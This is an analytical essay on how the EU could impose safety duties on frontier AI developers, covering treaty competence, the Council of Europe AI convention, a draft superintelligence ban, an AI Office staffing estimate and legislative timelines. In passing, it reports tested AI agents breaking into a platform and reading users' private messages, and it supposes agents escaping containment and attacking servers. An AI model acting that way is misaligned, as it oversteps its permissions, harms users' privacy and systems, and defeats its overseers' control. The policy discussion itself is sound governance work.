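The Council votes on a treaty by qualified majority, unless an internal EU law on the same subject would need unanimity. A member state, Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask the Court of Justice whether a planned treaty is compatible with the EU Treaties. If the Court finds it is not, the treaty cannot enter into force for the EU unless the parties amend it or the member states revise the EU Treaties.

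Article 218 does not give the EU power in any new area. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which concluded the convention, also had to cite a substantive legal basis, and it cites Article 114. A treaty on models that nobody sells would therefore raise the same doubts as an EU law on them. But the doubts would matter less, because the member states could join the treaty alongside the EU and supply any power the EU lacked.

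### Who negotiates for Europe?

The EU can gain the exclusive right to negotiate on a subject by adopting internal rules about it. The Court established this in a case about the European Road Transport Agreement (ERTA), which limited the hours that lorry crews could work. Several member states were negotiating the agreement during the 1960s. In 1969 the European Community, the EU's predecessor, adopted its own regulation on the same subject, and the Commission argued that the states could no longer negotiate for themselves.

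In the ERTA judgment (Case 22/70, 1971), the Court accepted the principle. Once the Community has common rules, member states may not make promises to other countries that affect those rules. Otherwise, a state could promise one limit on driving hours abroad while Community law required another at home. (The Commission still lost, because the talks had begun long before the regulation and a late change of negotiator might have endangered the agreement.)

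Article 3(2) TFEU now contains this principle, giving the EU exclusive power to conclude a treaty if doing so "may affect common rules or alter their scope". The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) cites later judgments that treat this condition as met when EU law already largely covers the area. The EU's power is not exclusive where both the treaty and the EU rules set only minimum standards, because a state can then go further than either requires without breaching the other. This exception is of little use to member states here because the AI Act mostly sets uniform rules.

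The Council applied this reasoning to the convention and decided that only the EU should join. A treaty on frontier safety would probably divide up differently:

| Subject of the treaty | Who could conclude it |
|---|---|
| Testing, securing and reporting on models sold in the EU | Most likely the EU alone, because the AI Act covers these matters |
| Exports of AI chips | The EU alone, as far as the treaty concerns trade |
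| Permits for training runs | Probably the EU and its member states together, at least until the EU has rules of its own |
| Military and intelligence models | The member states |

If one treaty covered all four subjects, it would be a "mixed" agreement, which the EU and each member state normally ratify separately. That can take many years. The EU's 2016 trade agreement with Canada still lacked several national ratifications eight years later. Most of that agreement has applied provisionally since 2017, and Article 218 would also allow provisional application of the EU's part of an AI treaty.

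Member state governments seem keen to keep taking part in international AI negotiations themselves. The preamble to the Council's decision leaves open who should conclude any future AI agreement and emphasises that the member states must be able to keep playing a "direct and active role". It also tells the Commission not to take any position on national security at the convention's meetings.

### The Council of Europe convention

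The convention requires its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the European Commission, governments must protect equality and privacy, make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and give them a remedy if the system violates their rights. They must also ensure that risks are assessed repeatedly, set up independent oversight, and consider whether some uses call for a ban or moratorium. Each party reports on its progress within two years of joining.

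The convention's exemptions exclude much of what matters for frontier safety. It does not cover national security or defence. For private companies, a government can either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The EU and Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second.

The convention also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That condition looks promising in light of the 2026 incidents. If an agent under test broke into a platform and read users' private messages, it would arguably interfere with their right to privacy, so the convention could apply where the AI Act may not.

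However, the EU has committed to implementing the convention only through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The Commission treats the research exemptions in the convention and the Act as equivalent, and the EU's declaration on private companies mentions placing AI systems on the market, making them available and using them, but not developing them. At most, a developer's lawyers might find the Act's exclusions slightly harder to rely on, because treaties rank above regulations in EU law, as the Council of the EU's *International agreements and the role of the Council* explains, and judges try to interpret regulations consistently with them.

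Even that effect is some way off, because the convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect about three months after the fifth. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it.

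The EU's exclusive power has slowed the treaty's entry into force. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from members. The EU's 27 countries are members, but they are not joining the treaty separately. The three ratifications therefore have to come from the other 19 members, 15 of which have signed.

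Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, cites the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's description of the convention as "expressive hard law". The convention has the form of a binding treaty, but so far it mainly lets governments show their support for regulating AI. Signatories have a fairly weak obligation not to defeat its purpose. If it enters into force, its parties will meet to interpret it and monitor progress, but their conference will not be a court and will not be able to impose penalties.

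The convention may still help someone in a country without an AI law who has lost a job or a benefit because of an algorithm. But it contains no computation threshold, no rule on securing model weights and no duty to let outsiders test a model. OpenAI would have practically the same duties in the EU without the convention.

### A draft ban on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until it can be made safe, which they accept might take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current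 methods.

The agreement divides training runs by computation:

| Training computation (operations) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The ban on training starts at a tenth of the AI Act's compute threshold for systemic-risk models. Companies could keep using existing models, but they could not train a new one with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

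*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, shows how approval might work. Before a training run between the two limits, the government concerned would report it to a new international agency and provide the training code and supervised access to the data. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the run could go ahead. The agency could demand copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying capabilities.

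#### Finding the chips

Governments can't see a training run from outside, so both texts rely on tracking the specialised chips it needs. The related draft would require every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to move to a declared site within 120 days. An H100 performs up to 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, so 16 of them working without a break would need at least:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years

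In practice it would take longer because chips rarely run at full speed. A cluster small enough to stay private is therefore too slow to break the ban quickly. But it could pass 10^22 operations in about a week, so the agency could easily miss smaller runs that someone should have reported.

Scher and colleagues propose locating existing chips through sales records, power consumption, inspections, whistleblowers and national intelligence services. Monitors would then check whether each declared cluster was running existing models or training new ones.

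#### Research limits and great powers

Limiting computation would not be enough for long, because better algorithms make a model of a given size more capable every year. Scher and colleagues therefore want to prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This prohibition is probably the most difficult part for the EU, because its Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific freedom and any treaty it joins has to respect the Charter. The Court might uphold a ban on a few precisely defined experiments, but probably not one on "dangerous AI research" in general.

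The agreement also depends on the United States and China, which would form its first executive council. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They expect the two countries together could persuade or pressure nearly everyone else, using export controls and sanctions. They admit the political will does not exist yet, and that the agreement would sacrifice useful technology, give up the American lead, and carry some risk of authoritarian abuse.

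Europe would have a smaller role under a treaty. The related draft gives permanent council seats to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, of which only France is in the EU. But the EU would still be important to chip controls, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

An agreement of this kind could do several things that no EU law can. It could prohibit a training run in Texas or Shenzhen even if the developer never sold anything in Europe. Under the related draft, governments promise not to exceed the limits themselves, so the limits would apply to armies and intelligence services as well as companies. Inspectors could check a cluster in another country, which would give each government some assurance that its rivals had stopped too. An EU halt order gives no such assurance, and a developer outside the EU might carry on.

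### The push for a global agreement

The EU's diplomatic aims are more modest. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen compared models to aircraft, which must pass tests before they fly. She called for independent bodies to evaluate models before release, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Some European politicians want to go further. Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială* reports that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

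In September, 20 countries, including Germany, Finland, Ireland and Canada, issued a joint statement at the United Nations. They proposed looking into a new international body that could write standards, make it possible to check compliance, and convene governments when models reach certain capability levels. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected any such global scheme the same day. A week later, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU would keep seeking an agreement despite American opposition, according to the Armenian news site mitk.am.

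The EU renewed its efforts in November, after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance, though it would take time, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The European Parliament has asked for an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. EU leaders also discussed AI in Dublin and will return to it on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. But the Council does not appear to have authorised negotiations on frontier safety, so the EU has yet to complete the second of the five steps.

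The new Congress may help less than EU officials hope. Only the president can ratify a treaty for the United States, and two-thirds of the Senate must approve it first. Congress could pass a domestic law similar to the EU's rules, but the law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

#### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada has proposed an AI safety body that might not need a treaty. In September its prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a global "technology stability" body, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the body would evaluate models before their release. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that he had discussed it with G7 ministers. On 3 December he said Canada wanted to "set something up very quickly",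 but did not confirm that the body would exist, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

The model is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created in 2009 after the financial crisis. It monitors the financial system and makes non-binding recommendations, which can still lead to binding law. In 2015 it published a standard for how much loss-absorbing funding the largest banks should have, and the EU wrote that standard into a regulation in 2019.

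An AI board could work in a similar way, and perhaps faster. If it published good methods for testing models, the AI Office could treat them as part of the state-of-the-art evaluation that Article 55 already requires. This would need no ratification and possibly no new law. But Canada has not explained how the board would get access to a model if the developer refused, and a board with no legal powers could not compel access.

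| Example duty | Council of Europe convention | Draft ban and related treaty | Technology Stability Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing before release | Only general risk assessment | The agency can examine models during training | Yes, but perhaps only if the developer agrees |
| Reporting of incidents during testing | No | Reports cover training runs, not incidents as such | Possibly, if members share warnings |
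| Containment and security | No specific rule | Declared sites for large clusters | Possibly, through recommendations |
| Prior authorisation of training | No | Yes, with a ban on the largest runs | No |
| Obedience to an order to halt | Governments need only consider a moratorium | Yes | No |

### From a treaty to a duty on a company

Article 216 TFEU makes treaties concluded by the EU binding on its institutions and member states, but does not mention companies. A court can sometimes apply a treaty directly if its wording is clear and unconditional, but a developer could hardly be fined for breaking a treaty that specifies no fine and names no authority to impose one. The Euratom Treaty is unusual in providing for inspectors and sanctions for companies.

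The EU normally passes a law to carry out a treaty. Governments adopted the Minamata Convention on mercury in 2013, and the EU passed a regulation restricting mercury in May 2017, the month it ratified the convention. To carry out a treaty that limited training runs, Parliament and the Council would have to define a run, choose an authority and set penalties. If they failed to agree, the EU would breach the treaty, but developers could continue their training runs.

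A treaty could, however, make an EU law requiring training permits easier to defend. Such permits are difficult to base on Article 114, the EU's internal market power, partly because no member state seems to require them. If all the member states had committed by treaty to license large training runs, they would probably write different licensing laws, and the EU could act to prevent that. The EU's 2001 copyright directive is a precedent, since it gave effect to two international treaties from 1996 and relied partly on the internal market power.

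Enforcement would be stronger inside the EU than outside it. A treaty that the EU has concluded becomes part of EU law, so the Commission could take a member state to the Court of Justice for ignoring it. If a country outside the EU ignored the treaty, the other parties could complain, impose sanctions or withdraw. A treaty with weak inspections might therefore restrain a French company such as Mistral much more reliably than a laboratory in a non-EU country that signed the treaty but did not enforce it.

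The EU could start with an agreement among willing countries, such as Canada, Norway and Japan, to use common tests, share incident reports and recognise each other's evaluators. This would save developers from repeating work. Such an agreement would be worth having and might take only a few years, but most frontier developers would still be training their models in a country that had not joined.

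## How do the routes compare?

Existing EU law can require a frontier developer to secure a released model and report serious incidents, but not to ask permission before a training run. In the table, "arguable" covers duties whose legal basis is uncertain and duties that a route supports only in part, as when it requires developers to report a model's theft but not its escape.

| Route | Independent testing | Incident reporting | Containment and security | Training permits | Order to halt |
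|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, released model | Arguable | Carries | Carries | Cannot | Carries (EU supply only) |
| AI Act, model released later | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Cannot | Arguable |
| Commission rules under the AI Act | Arguable | Carries | Carries | Cannot | Cannot |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Arguable | Cannot | Arguable | Cannot | Carries (consumer products only) |
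| Cyber Resilience Act | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Cannot | Arguable |
| Digital Services Act | Cannot | Cannot | Arguable | Cannot | Arguable |
| NIS2 Directive | Cannot | Arguable | Arguable | Cannot | Cannot |
| Product liability | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot |
| New law under Article 114, model meant for the EU market | Carries | Carries | Carries | Arguable | Carries for supply, arguable for training |
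| New law under Article 114, purely internal model | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| Environment power, biological risks only | Cannot | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| Export controls | Cannot | Cannot | Arguable | Cannot | Cannot |
| Emergency measures (Article 122) | Cannot | Cannot | Arguable | Cannot | Arguable |
| Flexibility clause (Article 352) | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
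| Change to the EU Treaties | Carries | Carries | Carries | Carries | Carries |
| New international treaty | Carries | Carries | Carries | Carries | Carries |

The AI Act supports almost none of the duties if a developer never releases its model. Product liability scores badly because it gives companies a reason to take care without requiring anything specific. The last two rows look strong partly because those texts are still unwritten and could contain whatever governments agree on. The Council of Europe's convention, which already exists, would get "cannot" in every column.

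### How long a new law takes

The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that amended it, followed the same procedure at very different speeds.

| Step | AI Act | Digital Omnibus on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 21 April 2021 | 19 November 2025 |
| Parliament's negotiating position | 14 June 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| Deal between Parliament and Council | 8 December 2023 | 7 May 2026 |
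| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 27 July 2026 |

The AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, and the Omnibus took eight. The Commission could not fine model providers under the Act until 2 August 2026, more than five years after proposing it and just over three years after Parliament included duties for general-purpose models in its June 2023 position. The three-year period is probably a better guide to how long a new frontier duty would take, because the 2021 draft contained no duties for those models.

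Even the Omnibus needed another round of talks in May after negotiators failed to agree in April, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament then approved the deal by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports. The Council adopted it on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

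Postponing duties was quicker than creating them mainly because there was a deadline. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and the standards that companies needed were not ready. Adopting the Omnibus before that date was a priority, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). If the talks had collapsed, companies would have had to comply without those standards. Opponents of a new duty can wait, because companies take on no new obligations if the talks fail.

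A delay is also easier to draft than a testing duty. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the legislature chose two fixed dates and did not tie them to the publication of standards. A testing duty would need a definition of the models it covers, rules on who may test them, an authority to supervise the work and penalties for refusing.

Critics also object to how the Commission handled the proposal. Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, signed by several organisations and experts, complains that the proposal went far beyond "technical changes" and that the Commission ignored basic democratic procedures. *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?*, by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, objects that the Commission blamed late standards without mentioning that it could have written temporary common specifications instead. This objection is fair, although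 the specifications would also have taken months.

The Omnibus also created two prohibitions quickly. One, a response to the Grok scandal, bans AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and the other covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Both began to apply on 2 December 2026, about a year after the scandal started. The bans were narrow, few politicians wanted to defend the practices, and the legislature could add the bans to a law that already had a deadline. A power to halt dangerous models might pass just as quickly after a bad enough incident, but a permit system probably would not, because it could delay every frontier developer's main business.

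### One duty by three routes

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in 2027 and wants its engineers, some of whom work in Dublin, to use it as a coding agent. The EU wants an independent evaluator to test the model first. The table gives rough time estimates for each route, counted from the day the Commission decides to act.

| | Broad reading of the AI Act | Amendment under Article 114 | International treaty |
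|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the duty applies | A few months | Two to four years | Five years or more |
| Votes needed | None | A majority in Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council | The same in the EU, plus ratification abroad and perhaps in all 27 member states |
| Likely court case | A developer contests a fine | An outvoted government seeks annulment | An EU institution or government asks for an opinion before the EU joins |
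| If the company refuses | A fine, while internal use continues | A fine and an order to stop using the model in the EU | Action by its home government, if that government has joined |

#### Reading the AI Act broadly

The Commission could revise its guidelines to explain that Article 55 covers internal use and that a state-of-the-art evaluation includes outside testers. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission's AI Office had already sent companies guidance on how to conduct external evaluations along with its first safety questions, according to TVN24.

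If the developer refused, the AI Office would first request documents. According to Mondaq, such a request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The AI Office could then evaluate the model itself, and the Commission could impose a fine. But its power to restrict a model applies to supply on the market, so the engineers could probably keep using the model throughout.

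A legal challenge could last for years. Google contested a 2017 competition fine over its shopping service until the Court of Justice upheld it in 2024. In this case, the Commission would have to persuade the judges that the AI Act covers the internal model and that Article 55 requires outside testing. If it had a 60% chance of winning each argument, and the two were independent, its overall chance would be:

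0.6 × 0.6 = 36%

These odds are guesses, but they show why a reading that sounds plausible at each step may still fail in court. But the Commission might get what it wants without winning a case, because many developers would rather pay for a test than challenge their regulator.

#### Amending the Act

An amendment would be more secure, but it would take time. The Commission would probably need about a year to gather evidence and write a proposal, given that it published its policy paper on AI 14 months before it proposed the AI Act. Negotiations could then take from eight months, as with the Omnibus, to more than three years, as with the original Act. Developers would also need time to find evaluators.

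The vote in the Council could be difficult because four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law. Germany and France together have about a third of the population, so they would need only two more countries of moderate size. In November 2023, Germany, France and Italy opposed binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Governments may be less hostile after the incidents of 2026, but they would still worry about the effect on European companies such as Mistral.

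If an outvoted government sued, the amendment would normally stay in force while the Court considered the case. The Czech challenge to the EU's firearms rules took a little over two years. A more immediate problem is that the developer could cut off its Dublin engineers and continue the work in California. To prevent this, the amendment would have to make the earlier test a condition of selling the model, or products built with it, in the EU.

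Proposing an amendment could also weaken the broad reading. A developer would argue to the Court that the Commission would not need to add internal models to the AI Act if the Act already covered them. The Commission could reduce this risk by calling the change a clarification, but a court would not have to agree.

#### Waiting for a treaty

The EU took almost four years to join the Council of Europe's convention, which required no new EU legislation and is still not in force. A treaty on frontier testing would be more contentious, and the EU would probably have to pass a law to implement it. Asking the Court for an opinion would add to the delay, as its opinion on the EU's trade agreement with Singapore took 22 months.

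The treaty would have one large advantage if the United States joined, because an American authority would then have to deal with the developer when it moved its testing to California. Without the United States, a treaty would add little for this developer.

### Is a new law needed?

The Commission says publicly that it already has the tools it needs. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a slowdown so that safety research could catch up, a Commission spokesperson responded that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, according to Soares. But the Commission's leadership may be less settled. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that President Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more and were worried about the economic and political consequences if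 other countries did not follow.

Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, also thinks the powers exist, but he says the AI Office lacks the staff, expertise and political support to use them. He does want new legislation on liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed him about the gap left by the withdrawn AI Liability Directive and the case for a new European approach. Axel Voss, a German centre-right MEP, shares some of these complaints, although he belongs to von der Leyen's party. He said enforcement was not at the level he would like and that the Commission had neglected liability.

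In November, the civil society organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to the European Council, which brings together the EU's national leaders. Two members of Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they asked the EU to enforce the AI Act fully, moving from information requests to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also want the EU to verify companies' claims, because the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations.

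A developer could report a total below the computation threshold by leaving out the computation it used to generate synthetic data. The AI Office can demand records, but it needs people who can tell from those records whether the total is right, and a new law would not remove that need.

Some national governments want more than enforcement. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that Finland and Estonia have called for an EU plan for responding to serious AI incidents. Hungary wants a team of security-cleared independent evaluators and national contact points for cases in which a provider loses control of a model. It has also proposed placing external evaluators inside frontier laboratories, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Companies could accept these evaluators voluntarily, but requiring a company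 to admit them before it releases a model would raise all the doubts about the AI Act's scope.

Many European founders want less regulation. In autumn 2026, 59 entrepreneurs and scientists signed The54's *Europe Cannot Sleep Through the AI Revolution* (2026), an open letter whose first demand is "Simplification over Suffocation". The signatories include the chief executives of ElevenLabs and DeepL and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They want binding cuts to red tape that go beyond the Omnibus, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo agrees that the AI Act overregulates. She argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and only gave Brussels more time.

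These complaints are mostly about burdens on European start-ups and high-risk systems, so they give little reason to oppose duties for the few companies that train frontier models. Meta made a more relevant complaint when it refused to sign the Code of Practice in 2025, saying the Code went far beyond the AI Act. If Meta is right, the Commission cannot use the Code to show that existing law is sufficient, and anyone who wants the Code's measures to bind Meta has a stronger case for legislation.

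The Commission and Benifei are largely right about released models, because the AI Office has barely begun to use its powers over them, but they are much less convincing about models that developers do not release. More staff would not allow the AI Office to refuse permission for a training run, because no EU law gives it that power.

### Can the AI Office do the work?

The AI Office needs technical staff whether the EU enforces the current Act or passes a new one. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) put the unit that evaluates frontier models at 36 people in July. Uuk reports that the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40 two months later. The Code's chairs had wanted 100 people.

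McNeil reported for the Associated Press in July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies, though some of them may already be included in the other staff counts. But five members of Parliament from different political groups had warned the Commission in May that the planned resources did not match the work ahead.

A simple estimate gives an idea of the workload. Suppose 20 people in the unit can evaluate models, each works 220 days a year, and an evaluation takes six of them 20 working days, the minimum period that the Code suggests for outside testers:

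(20 × 220) ÷ (6 × 20) ≈ 37 evaluations a year

If the ten or so companies that received the AI Office's safety questions each released a new model or major version every three months, there would be about 40 a year to evaluate, and those 20 people would have no time to investigate incidents or check safety reports. The AI Office does not have to test every release, but a permit system would add another decision for each large training run, and developers would complain if a staff shortage delayed those decisions.

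Staff numbers may understate how hard expertise is to obtain. Virkkunen told journalists that models had become so advanced that they were increasingly difficult to evaluate, and that the work required talent and enough time. According to The Next Web, the AI Office and its outside evaluators also struggled to get access to some frontier models in 2026, including Anthropic's Mythos.

There are reasonable replies to this pessimism. The access problems arose before the enforcement powers began in August. The Commission is also building secure test environments of its own, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The AI Office can appoint outside experts, and tips sent through a whistleblower tool may help it decide where to look. It could also share work with other teams. Uuk describes researcher Lena-Maria Böswald's proposal that the AI Office and the Commission's platform regulators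 connect their risk assessments.

Developers could also pay for their own supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms already pay the Commission an annual fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. A profit-based fee would raise little from a loss-making frontier developer, so a fee based on turnover or training computation would work better. Either would require an amendment, but should be easier to defend than a training permit. The money would not help immediately, because specialists take time to recruit and the best-paid ones already work for the companies the AI Office supervises.

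### Would developers leave the European market?

The EU's other main constraint is that its threats work only if developers want European customers. In Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, Daan Juijn, research director at the Arq Foundation, a think tank, argues that the AI Act assumes American providers will want to keep the European market. He expects computing power to become very scarce, and argues that providers would then have little incentive to stay.

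Suppose a developer earns €10 billion a year from Europe. When it has computing power to spare, leaving would cost it most of that income. But if customers elsewhere are queuing for the same computers and would pay 95% of the European price, leaving would cost much less:

€10 billion × 5% = €500 million a year

When computing power is scarce, a developer would still pay €20 million for an independent test, but it might refuse to leave a €2 billion-a-year training cluster idle for three months while it waited for a permit, because that would cost €500 million. Scarcity therefore weakens the EU's leverage most on the expensive duties, which also have the weakest legal support.

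Not every developer could leave so easily. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell many other products in Europe and would not want to fight the Commission while keeping those businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic could leave more easily, but they would lose customers to rivals and might not win them back when chips became plentiful again. Developers also gain less by leaving if other countries adopt similar rules. Virkkunen thinks the United States is reaching the same protections through its courts and state laws (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*).

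That last reply is uncertain, because state laws may conflict or Congress may override them. American policy can also weaken the EU's position directly by restricting access to models, since the EU gains little by threatening to ban a model that Europeans are not allowed to use. In June 2026 the US administration restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for users outside the United States, according to the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026).

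Juijn and his co-authors want Europe to build leverage through data centres, chips and energy, and through a coalition with countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea. Finland and Estonia also see European frontier models as a source of influence. This could help in the long run, but the investment gap with the United States is very large. The Commission wants about €200 billion of mostly private investment in data centres by 2036, and Juijn says the large American cloud companies spend that much in a single quarter.

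Losing access to a model would also hurt European companies that rely on it, which may make the Commission reluctant to carry out its threat. A developer's departure would protect Europeans only from the product it stopped selling. The developer's agents could still escape from a test in California and attack a server in Paris, and the Commission would have lost its best means of making the developer answer questions about the attack.
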